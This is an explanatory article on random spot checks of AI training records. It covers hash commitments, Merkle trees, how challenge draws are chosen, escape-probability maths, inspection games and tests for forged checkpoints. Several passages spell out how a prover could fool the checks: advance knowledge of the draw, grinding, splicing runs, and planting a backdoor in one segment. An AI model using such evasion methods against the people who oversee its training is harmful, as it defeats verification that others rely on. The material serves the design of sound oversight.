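# Random spot checks on AI training records: commitment timing, the source of randomness and advance knowledge of checks

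## How a sampled check on training records works

A random spot check on AI training records lets a developer show an outside party that it trained a model the way it says it did. The developer records the training run and hands over a short code that commits it to the record's contents. A random draw then picks a few stretches of the run, and an inspector repeats the computation for those stretches and compares the results with the record. Researchers have proposed the procedure for regulators who oversee companies and for rival states that want to limit what each other's developers train.

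A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training changes in small steps. In each step, chips process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output was from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. An agreement might cap the amount of computation in a run, ban certain data from it, or limit the share of steps that use reinforcement learning (training by reward). Someone outside the building can't see whether a run meets these terms. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a harmless run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

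Shavit calls the party that trains the model the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies. Shavit and Cankaya both treat the prover as a "covert adversary", which will break the rules only if it gains by doing so and can still appear compliant. A check against such a party can leave some cheating possible, as long as the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain.

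The training transcript is the prover's record of a training run. It contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, along with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the model's errors to adjust the weights. A segment is the stretch of training from one checkpoint to the next. To check a segment, the verifier loads its starting checkpoint, reruns the training on the recorded data, and sees whether this reproduces the ending checkpoint.

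### Why the verifier does not repeat the whole run

Shavit gives four reasons against checking a training run by repeating all of it. A full repetition would take as much computing as the original run. It would expose the prover's data, settings and weights, which are trade or state secrets. It would not give the same result, because tiny hardware-level differences in arithmetic build up until two repetitions of the same run diverge. And the prover might construct a second, false transcript that ends in exactly the right weights.

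Re-running only a sample of short training segments takes less computation than repeating the whole run, and it avoids most of the drift because numerical differences have little time to build up. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a sampled check on small neural networks. For one network that took 24.8 seconds to train, re-running ten segments took 0.38 seconds. (Their full procedure takes more computation than retraining, because the verifier also trains a reference model.) To protect the prover's secrets, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from all networks. The prover loads its secrets there, and only a verdict comes out. Forged transcripts remain an open problem, with or without sampling.

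### Hashes and Merkle trees

The check works only if the prover cannot rewrite the record after learning which segments the verifier wants. The tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a checkpoint of several terabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or recover a file from its hash unless they could have guessed the file.

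A prover makes a commitment to a record by giving the verifier its hash. The verifier cannot read the record from the hash, but when the prover later produces a file, a step called the opening, the verifier can check whether it matches the hash.

One hash of the whole transcript would fix it, but the prover would then have to produce the whole transcript to open any part. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in layers. Take a run of four segments, S₁ to S₄. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The prover computes:

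- h₁ = H(S₁), h₂ = H(S₂), h₃ = H(S₃), h₄ = H(S₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The prover publishes only the root, R. Changing any segment changes its hash, then the hash above it, then R, so R commits the prover to all four segments and their order.

Suppose the verifier asks for segment 3. The prover sends S₃ and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes S₃ to get h₃, joins it to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes once more. If the result equals R, then S₃ is the segment the prover committed to in third place. The other three segments stay secret. The hashes sent with a segment are its Merkle path, which gains one hash each time the number of segments doubles. A run of about a million segments needs a path of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

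### Commit, draw, open, re-run

*SciCheck* is a convenient worked case, since its spot check follows the four steps closely.

The prover first commits to its training records. Nguyen and colleagues divide a training run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the prover stores the starting checkpoint, a list of the batches used and the final weights. At the end of every epoch (one full pass through the training data), it builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's segments and posts the root on a ledger, a shared log that reveals any later change.

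Next, a public rule turns a random number, the seed, into the challenge, which is the list of segments the prover must open. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the seed from the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which does not yet exist when the root is published. Their check drew ten segments per run, out of 83 in their smallest case, an image classifier.

The prover opens the listed segments by sending their contents and Merkle paths, which the verifier uses to recompute the root hash. In Cankaya's design, a prover fails outright if it cannot produce a file or if the file does not match its hash. Cankaya acknowledges that a stray bit flip can cause a mismatch, so the two sides must agree before they start on how to investigate one.

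Finally, the verifier re-runs each opened segment and compares the resulting weights with those the prover committed to. Different chips do not always produce exactly the same results, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the re-run's final weights and the committed ones, then divide it by the distance between the re-run's starting and final weights. An honest segment scores close to 0. If the prover never trained the segment and committed the same checkpoint for its start and end, the score is 1.

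The limit is hard to set. The verifier derived it from its own honest re-runs, and for the image classifier it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A loose limit can let incomplete training pass. In one case the prover stopped after 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the segment passed with a score of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65. The check rejected every run in which the prover had tampered with all the steps. Runs with only a tenth invented often passed, nearly always because the draw missed the invented part. The next section calculates those odds. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged specifically to survive re-running. Earlier research had shown that such forgery can take less computation than honest training.

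### What happens if the draw comes first

Suppose an agreement bans certain data, and the prover trained on it in segments 1, 2 and 4 of the earlier four-segment run. Before publishing a root, the prover learns that the challenge will cover only segment 3. It makes sure the entry for segment 3 is true, writes false entries for the other three, builds the tree and publishes R.

The verifier now asks for segment 3. The Merkle path leads to R, the re-run reaches the recorded weights, and the verifier accepts. Every step worked as designed, but the verifier has learned nothing about the other three quarters of the run. The hash does not prevent this, because it fixes whatever the prover put in, true or false. Requiring each segment to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended would not help either. Nobody will re-run the false segments, so the prover can give them whatever endpoints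 they need to join up with the honest one.

In a run of 1,000 segments with a challenge of ten, a prover that knows which segments will be checked only has to do one percent of the work honestly. Even if it gets the list after training, it can go back and compute those ten segments properly, as long as it has not yet committed. Any information about the challenge that reaches the prover before the commitment is therefore foreknowledge, and even partial information helps. In *SciCheck*, for example, the prover commits one epoch at a time and sees that epoch's draws before the next epoch begins. If the total is fixed at ten, the prover knows after the tenth draw that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues point this out and suggest selecting each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that early draws reveal nothing about later ones.

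The experiments did not test the order of commitment and draw. The program drew all ten segments at the start of each run and did not yet include the ledger commitments. This did not affect the results because the simulated forgers ignored the list of drawn segments, but a real forger would use it.

### Three requirements on the challenge

The prover's side must not be able to influence the challenge, or to predict it before committing. Others must be able to confirm afterwards that the challenge was drawn fairly.

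A procedure can meet some of these requirements but not others. If an inspector rolls dice in private after the commitment, the prover can't predict or influence the result, but no third party can tell whether the inspector rolled the dice or chose what to check. A list published a year ahead is easy to confirm, but it is useless because the prover can read it before committing. If a public formula computes the challenge from the commitment alone, anyone can repeat the calculation, but the prover can make trivial changes to its record and recompute the challenge until it gets a convenient list, a practice known as grinding.

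The verifier must not steer the challenge either. Cankaya assumes a verifier that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data, and such a verifier would challenge the segments most worth seeing. Confirmation by others matters most between states, where a failed check amounts to an accusation and other governments have to decide whom to believe.

The protocol in *OVIG* (2026), in which a committee re-runs parts of a provider's training, is designed to achieve all three at once. Its seed is a hash of several items joined together, including the commitment to the final model, the Merkle root of the recorded states, and a random value that becomes available only after the provider has posted its commitments. That value can be a block hash or the output of a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. The late value keeps the provider from predicting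 the challenge, the root ties the draw to one record, and anyone can recompute the seed. Whether someone could influence the late value depends on its source.

### Proposals and prototypes

Shavit's paper first proposed the scheme as a way to enforce rules on large training runs. The idea of re-running sampled segments comes from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let a developer prove ownership of a model. Shavit's problem is harder because the prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. The proposal adds a requirement that the chips log snapshots of the weights, which the transcript must match. Shavit called it a high-level design and listed the problems others would have to solve.

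Later proposals dealt with agreements between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include partial re-running in a data center that both sides trust, a requirement they call "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make re-running part of one of six layers of verification. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to test for data and code designed to fool the re-running. Cankaya's draft proposes replacing chips that both rivals trust with three small clusters inside the prover's data center, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The system would release a verdict only when the outputs of all three agree.

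Hardware trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

No regime of sampled re-runs is in force between states. By late September 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) said that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in a December 1 survey of the field titled *Recent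 work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, says the technical tools are not ready to deploy. According to the survey, if states agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

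## How many segments to check, and what foreknowledge does to the odds

If the prover falsified some segments of a run and the spot check draws only honest ones, the verifier accepts a false record. The probability of this, called the escape probability (ε), depends on the number of segments in the run (N), the number the prover falsified (F) and the number the verifier re-runs (k).

### The escape probability

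Assume for the moment that re-running always exposes a false segment, and that every set of k segments is equally likely to be the challenge. The first pick lands on an honest segment with probability (N − F)/N. That leaves one honest segment fewer in the pool, so the second pick is honest with probability (N − F − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The false record passes only if all k picks are honest, so ε is the product of k fractions:

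ε = (N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use the same product to plan audits of fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) by an outside contractor. While k is a small part of N, every fraction is close to 1 − F/N, which gives a handier approximation:

ε ≈ (1 − F/N)^k

The approximation comes out slightly too high, so a verifier who relies on it checks a few segments more than necessary.

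The standing example is a training run of N = 10,000 segments, of which the prover falsified F = 100, or one percent. If the verifier re-runs k = 300 segments, or three percent of the run, the exact probability that the prover escapes detection is 4.68 percent (the approximation gives 4.90). Re-running k = 450 segments, or 4.5 percent of the run, lowers that probability to 0.98 percent (approximation 1.09).

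The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. In a run of a million segments with 10,000 false ones, 300 checks still leave an escape probability of 4.9 percent, although they cover only 0.03 percent of the run. Solving the approximation for k gives k ≈ ln ε / ln(1 − F/N), where ln is the natural logarithm. Nguyen and colleagues use this to find that 29 checks catch at least 95 percent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are false. If one percent are false, the same formula gives 299 checks.

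Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on small networks roughly match the formula. With ten checks, the formula puts the escape probability at no more than 35 percent for runs that are one-tenth false. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing AI providers, gives an equivalent figure, a detection chance of about 65 percent when a client checks 10 blocks out of 1,000 and 100 are false. Nguyen and colleagues measured escape rates of 31 to 49 percent, depending on the network. The highest rate came from the image classifier, where the ten draws missed every invented segment in 21 of 45 runs. The exact odds of such a miss for that network were 30 percent, which would be 13 or 14 runs. When the forger invented 30 percent of the run, 2 to 4 percent of runs passed, against a predicted 3 percent, and none passed when it invented half.

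### What the odds become when the prover knows or chooses

The formula holds only if the false segments are fixed before an independent draw. Xia and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and *OVIG* lists it among its trust assumptions.

If the prover knows the whole list of segments to be checked before it commits, the chance of detection drops to zero. In the running example, it could falsify all 9,700 unchecked segments and still pass.

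How much partial knowledge helps the prover depends heavily on what it learns. If it learns 150 of the 300 segments to be checked, it can keep those honest and falsify others, which raises its escape probability from 4.7 to about 21 percent. If it instead learns of 100 segments that the verifier will not check, just one percent of the run, it can put all its falsifications there and escape for certain, as it could with the full list.

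A leak may also be only a possibility. Let q be the probability that the list reaches the prover in time. With probability q the prover escapes for certain, and otherwise it faces the ordinary odds, so its overall escape probability is

q + (1 − q)ε

More checks reduce ε but do not change q. At q = 5 percent, going from 300 checks to 450 lowers the escape probability from 9.4 to 5.9 percent. No realistic number of checks brings it below 5 percent, because that would require leaving fewer than F segments unchecked, which in the example means re-running more than 9,900 of the 10,000.

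This calculation assumes that the prover falsifies its record whether or not it gets the list. A more patient prover would cheat only when it had the list, so the verifier would never detect a violation.

The prover may also have no advance knowledge but some choice. Suppose it can look at T independent draws and keep the one it likes best. Every draw catches it with probability 1 − ε, and it fails only if all T do, so its escape probability is

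1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a prover can choose among ten draws of 300 checks each, the chance that at least one draw misses every bad segment is 38 percent. With a hundred draws, it is 99 percent. A prover can get this choice by grinding, which means changing its inputs and redrawing until the result suits it, or by revealing its contribution last in a joint draw.

| Escape probability, N = 10,000 and F = 100 | k = 300 | k = 450 | k = 1,000 |
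|---|---|---|---|
| No foreknowledge | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| List leaks with probability 1% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| List leaks with probability 5% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Prover picks from 10 draws | 38% | 9.4% | 0.03% |
| Prover picks from 100 draws | 99% | 63% | 0.3% |
| Prover has the full list | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier can overcome the many-draws problem by checking more segments, because ε falls exponentially as k grows. About 1,540 checks would hold the escape probability to 5 percent even against a million draws. But extra checks soon stop helping against a leak, and the only remedy is to make the leak less likely.

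### Shavit's estimate for inspecting chips

The same reasoning applies to a different kind of sample. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, inspectors visit a random selection of chips to read the weight snapshots logged there. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to start the re-running of its transcript. The verifier must inspect at least s chips in every monitoring period, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ/T)

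Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the amount of computation that makes a run subject to the rules, a is the computation one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. C is the number of chips the prover owns, f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day, and Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days. A run of size H needs H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the share of the prover's chips that took part, which corresponds to F/N. The factor with the exponential is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot. The last factor reduces the number of inspections per period when the run is long enough to span several periods.

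Consider a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, hidden among ten million Nvidia H100 chips. It takes 3,640 chip-days, or about 121 chips for 30 days. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, 95 percent of those chips will have logged something within the month. Each inspection then has roughly a 1 in 87,000 chance of finding evidence, and a 90 percent chance of detection requires about 200,000 inspections a month. Shavit's table gives these yearly totals for the same settings:

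| Size of forbidden run | Training computation (operations) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |

Large runs are much easier to find than small ones because they occupy more chips. When a run would need a large share of the prover's chips, the table lists more inspections than the formula gives. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations among 100,000 chips, it lists 60 a year instead of about 45. Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide regime would need. With ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require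 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These are 2023 figures, when ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock. A larger stock requires more inspections, and so do faster chips, because the same run can be hidden on fewer of them. The calculation also assumes that the prover uses every chip at full capacity, that snapshots occur at random times, and that the run is at least twice the size of the threshold H, because a snapshot taken before the run reaches H can't show that the run exceeded it. Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 percent. Pooling chips from several companies hides a run better, because each company's share may be tiny. Inspectors can counter this by sampling from all the companies as if they were one prover, but that requires many more inspections.

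Foreknowledge would undo this sample too. A prover that knew which chips the inspectors would pick could keep the run off them.

### Why the verifier should draw at random, and what it can announce

The formula used so far assumes that the verifier picks segments at random. The case for doing so comes from inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The RAND Corporation memorandum starts from the point that a sampling system must account for possible tampering with the pool being sampled.

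In a simple game, the verifier decides whether to check one segment and the prover decides whether to record it truthfully, without either knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the verifier's payoff and the second is the prover's. The values are invented, but their order is realistic, because checking uses the verifier's resources and a violation is bad for the verifier even when caught, though worse when missed.

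| | Prover is truthful | Prover falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Verifier does not check | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

No fixed choice is stable. If the verifier always checks, the prover is truthful and the verifier would rather not check, but if it never checks, the prover falsifies. The verifier can instead check with some probability p. Falsifying then gives the prover an expected payoff of −9p + (1 − p), or 1 − 10p. This is zero at p = 0.1, so the prover does better by being truthful at any higher rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the general rule for this threshold. When the truthful payoff is zero, the threshold equals the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

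If the verifier keeps its rate secret, then in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone, the verifier still checks 10 percent of the time, but the prover falsifies 20 percent of the time. At that falsification rate, the verifier's average loss is 2 per segment whether or not it checks. If the verifier instead announces the 10 percent rate and binds itself to it, the prover gains nothing by falsifying and complies. (At exactly 10 percent the prover is indifferent, but the verifier could announce a slightly higher rate.) The verifier's average loss falls from 2 to 0.1, all of it from the occasional check.

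Michael Maschler introduced this idea, called inspector leadership, in 1966, and von Stengel extended it to inspectees that may violate the rules many times. *Inspection Games*, a 1995 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, describes it as a natural fit for inspection problems. It works because the prover can use the announced rate to calculate the average loss from cheating, while every segment remains at risk of being checked. If the inspector instead announced which segments it had drawn, the prover would record those truthfully and falsify the others for a sure gain of 1 each.

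The verifier must be able to commit to its checks. Once the prover complies, each check lowers the verifier's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the verifier has a reason to skip the checks it promised. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides, with a probability others can verify, whether an inspection takes place. A public random draw could do the same for training records, so that the verifier no longer chooses whether to check.

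The penalty needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how much the prover falsifies. At 300 checks in 10,000, a single false segment has a 3 percent chance of discovery, so the penalty must be more than 32 times the gain. A prover that falsifies 100 segments has a 95 percent chance of discovery, and a penalty of a twentieth of its total gain is enough to deter it. No penalty deters a prover that already has the list of segments to be checked. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) build a check that re-runs random stages of the training and is meant to make cheating unprofitable without having to catch every instance of it.

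In games played over several rounds, the inspectee may be able to tell when no inspections remain. In von Stengel's version with an announced rate, the inspectee can count the inspections, so it obeys the rules as long as any remain and breaks them at every opportunity after the last. Nguyen and colleagues' fixed total of ten draws has the same weakness.

A checker can target segments that look suspicious instead of drawing uniformly, but a forger who knows the selection rule can try to evade it. The original Proof-of-Learning method re-ran the segments with the largest changes in the weights. According to Zhao and colleagues, other researchers then designed forgeries to get around that rule. Xia and colleagues draw part of the sample from steps with unusual reported errors or weight changes and the rest from the whole run. In tests on a model with seven billion parameters, the suspicious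 group contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps that the provider had skipped.

On a smaller model, the targeted draw reduced the time for a complete audit by 49 and 67 percent in two learning-rate cases. But when skipped steps stayed out of the suspicious group, it took 38 percent longer than a uniform draw with the same chance of hitting a false step. Xia and colleagues set these sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real verifier would not know. The prover also writes the reports used to identify suspicious steps, so it can smooth them to hide false steps from a targeted draw, though this would not affect a uniform draw.

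### False segments that pass, and violations too small to hit

The escape formula treats re-running as a perfect test. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use the statistician's term "error of the second kind" for an inspection that clears a guilty party. If a false segment passes its re-run with probability β, the share of segments that would give the prover away shrinks from F/N to (1 − β)F/N, and the approximation becomes

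ε ≈ (1 − (1 − β)F/N)^k

If a forged segment passes its check half the time (β = 0.5), the escape probability at 300 checks in the standing example rises from under 5 percent to about 22 percent, and it takes around 600 checks to bring it back down to 5 percent. The partly trained segment that got through Nguyen and colleagues' check was one such pass. This calculation also assumes that each pass is independent of the others. If a prover has a forging method that beats the re-run every time, β = 1 and no number of checks will catch the forgery.

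Spot checks will often miss violations confined to a few segments, even if re-running a segment always exposes a false one. With 300 checks across 10,000 segments, a single false segment escapes 97 percent of the time, and ten false segments all escape 74 percent of the time. Reducing the chance that all ten escape to 5 percent would take about 2,590 checks, more than a quarter of the run.

A serious violation can fit into a single segment. Xia and colleagues point out that after a prover tampers with the weights once, every later step can be computed correctly from the altered state. The damage lasts through the rest of training, but only one segment fails its re-run, so F = 1. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Their check would have only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance, depending on the network, of catching a backdoor that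 a developer planted by tampering with a single segment.

A prover can also splice together stretches of different genuine runs. Baker and colleagues call this "glue-ing" and note that it leaves discrepancies only at the joins, which a random sample is likely to miss. They suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment instead. One such test could compare the hash of each segment's final weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights, which requires no re-running. This would expose a direct join between two runs, but a forger could pass the test by inventing one segment to connect them. The verifier would then again have a 3 percent chance of finding the invented segment.

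## What the prover must commit to, and at what point in the run

Having the prover commit to its training data before the run can guard against forged segments that would pass a re-run. A prover that already knows the checkpoints can search for innocent-looking data that lead from one to the next. It cannot do this if it had to commit to the data before it knew which weights the run would produce.

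The prover can commit before, during or after the run.

| When | What the prover commits to | What it can still invent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Code, settings, data in order, starting weights | Every checkpoint after the start |
| During training | Each checkpoint as the run produces it | All later checkpoints, and the data unless it committed to them too |
| After training | One root for the whole record | Nothing, but it had the whole run in which to invent a record |

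It is best to combine a committed plan with commitments during the run. Once the prover has committed to a plan, the true checkpoints follow from it almost exactly, so an invented checkpoint will normally fail if the verifier re-runs that segment. Commitments during the run then limit the time available for forgery. Suppose the example run of 10,000 segments takes 100 days. If the prover sends only a single root at the end, it can revise any segment until the last day. If it must send a root every day, it has one day to forge at most 100 segments, and these must connect to the checkpoints it has already committed.

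### Committing to the plan before training

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) could log a hash of the settings and data batches at the start of training, and snapshots of the weights later. The hash commits the prover to its training plan before it knows which weights the training will pass through or when the chip will take a snapshot. The prover therefore can't prepare a false plan that leads to the weights in the snapshot. Shavit presents this as a promising idea and leaves the search for a provably secure method to others.

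The plan has to cover the starting weights. Otherwise the prover could present a snapshot from late in one run as the untrained starting point of another. It could also report one long run as a series of short ones, each beginning where the last stopped. Shavit would require the prover to generate the starting weights for every run with a public pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number into a long random-looking string, and to report the number it used. The verifier can then run the same generator on that number and compare the weights.

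In fine-tuning, the prover must instead commit to the existing model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to the initial model and to a tree of hashes with one entry per training example. A manifest ties the data sources, the preprocessing code and the rules for eligible data to the same commitment. A shared random number can then select the batches, so the verifier can work out which examples belong in each. The trainer supplies a zero-knowledge proof for each step, which lets the verifier check that the step was correct without re-running it or seeing the data. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

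### Tying the starting weights and the data order to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, bind a run to its dataset without a dated commitment. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes in order, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The output, s, is a training seed, separate from the challenge seed. Public generators turn s into the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A verifier who has the dataset, or only the hashes of its items, can repeat this calculation.

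If the prover changes a single bit of one data item, it gets a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order. If it trains on banned data and later reports a clean dataset, the saved checkpoints will match neither the starting weights nor the order that the clean dataset produces. Earlier researchers had forged Proof-of-Learning records by picking convenient starting weights, or by making or rearranging data to push the weights toward a target. The training seed is meant to block both methods. The number r lets the prover run several experiments on the same data, but it also allows the prover to try many seeds and keep the one it likes.

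Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding another seed that produces the same final weights would take an infeasible number of tries. The argument fails for the simplest linear models, which reach the same weights from any starting point. The exact conditions under which it holds for large networks are still unknown.

A model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so the verifier can check the data order without repeating the training. It takes some items from a segment and measures the model's error on them at the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the reported order is true, the error on most of these items should fall more than the error on the median item in the dataset. If the order is false, only about half should pass this test. With 100 items, 65 or more would pass by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

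In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained the version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that has 124 million parameters (weights). They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps to divide the run into 18 segments. They then simulated several kinds of forgery.

One false record combined two GPT-2 runs, switching from the first to the second after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data used before it. In another false record, the forger trained honestly up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest by averaging between those weights and a final set. The model's error on held-out data looked smooth, but a memorization test on 1 percent of the training data exposed the averaged checkpoints. The tests also distinguished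 honest segments from segments where the prover had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data.

Added data was harder to find. The memorization test missed a segment with 50 percent more data than reported, because the verifier cannot test items it doesn't know about. But the extra training moved the weights further than in neighboring segments, and so did adding 5 percent extra data from a different source (computer code). A verifier could take that as a reason to re-run the segment.

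These tests take little enough compute to run on every segment, so they could find a single join that a random draw of segments would probably miss. But they still depend on a secret draw of items, because a prover that knew which 1 percent the verifier would test could train properly on those and skip others.

At that sampling rate, the checks take 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. They require the equivalent of four passes over 1 percent of the data, and measuring an error takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the fraction is 4 × 0.01 / 3. Re-running a segment adds another 5.6 percent, because the run has only 18 segments.

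Choi and colleagues list several cases the method misses. A prover can add a modest amount of data in a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor or include copyrighted text. It can make small direct changes to the weights. It might also hide a large change by using a lower learning rate than it reports, or combine attacks that the tests would catch separately. The memorization effect appears to weaken near the end of training, and all the experiments used language models.

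*OVIG* later tested a memorization check of this kind, adapted to segments of ten steps, against an attacker that steered a model toward chosen wrong answers. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the attacker succeeded in 86 percent of cases, the same rate as with no check.

### Snapshots at random moments

A committed plan doesn't stop the prover from training something else, so the verifier also needs evidence from the run itself. Shavit proposes taking it from the chips' memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip, copies its piece to storage that the prover controls, and computes a hash of it. The firmware stores the hash in memory that only it can write to. Alternatively, the chip sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts and waits for an acknowledgement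 before resuming.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a prover that knew the schedule could load substitute weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Even a very short warning might be enough. Shavit considers letting a central server trigger the snapshots, but the prover could then swap the weights before passing the signal on to the chip.

Freezing one chip for a snapshot may force other chips in the run to wait, so Shavit wants snapshots to be as rare as detection allows. The firmware must be able to identify which part of the memory holds the weights, and the prover must not be able to replace the firmware with a version that logs nothing. Each snapshot covers only one chip's piece of the model, so a forger might try to build a false model around a genuine piece. Shavit argues informally that this would be about as hard as forging the whole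 transcript.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the commit-then-draw order to single training steps. Before each update, the system records short numerical summaries of the weights and optimizer state, together with a commitment to the batch the trainer declares. It then records summaries of the result the trainer reports, and a random draw then determines whether the update is challenged. If the trainer wants to save a checkpoint, the system hashes it together with the record of the update that produced it. This leaves the trainer very little time to invent anything, but the system has to keep a record of every update.

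### One root after training

*OVIG* combines a plan made before training with a single root at the end. A model owner pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The owner publishes Merkle roots for the initial model and the dataset, along with the settings, random numbers, data order and numerical precision. This determines which data the provider must use at every step. The owner also publishes the tolerance for later comparisons, so nobody can adjust it after seeing a result.

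The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and posts one root over all the saved states in order. Each state ends one interval and starts the next, so adjacent intervals cannot have different weights at the checkpoint they share. The protocol checks that the sequence starts with the published model and ends with the delivered one before the draw selects the intervals to re-run. The provider can invent any intermediate state before it posts the root, but it can no longer choose data to fit that state.

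A committee re-runs the selected intervals and compares gradients, which show how the data would change the weights at the end of each interval. In the tests, this exposed every interval where the provider had cut corners, for instance by dropping a tenth of a batch. Comparing gradients matters more as the intervals get longer. For a run of a million steps, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. With intervals that long, a simple comparison of weights missed every attempt to steer Qwen3-4B toward wrong answers, while the gradient comparison caught them all.

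Auditing 5 percent of these intervals with a five-member committee would require 14.3 percent more computation, based on measurements with 24.9 million trainable weights. The committee would re-run 25 of 500 intervals, so a provider that falsified five would escape detection 77 percent of the time. *OVIG* therefore also requires the provider to put down a deposit that it can lose if an interval fails the audit.

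Between rival states, there would be no customer to write the plan, so the prover would have to write it and commit to its hash. The verifier would check the plan's contents later, under whatever secrecy rules the two sides had agreed on.

### Hashing all the traffic

In most of these schemes, the prover chooses what goes into the record it commits to. Two 2026 proposals remove that choice by hashing all the traffic on a data center's network links as it passes.

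In Cankaya's design, a network tap copies the traffic on a link and hashes it in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and both sides record when the hashes arrive. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which files or computations. The prover can make false claims in the manifest but cannot change the hashes to match them. When the verifier later challenges some of the hashes, the prover must produce the matching traffic and an explanation that a re-run of the computation confirms.

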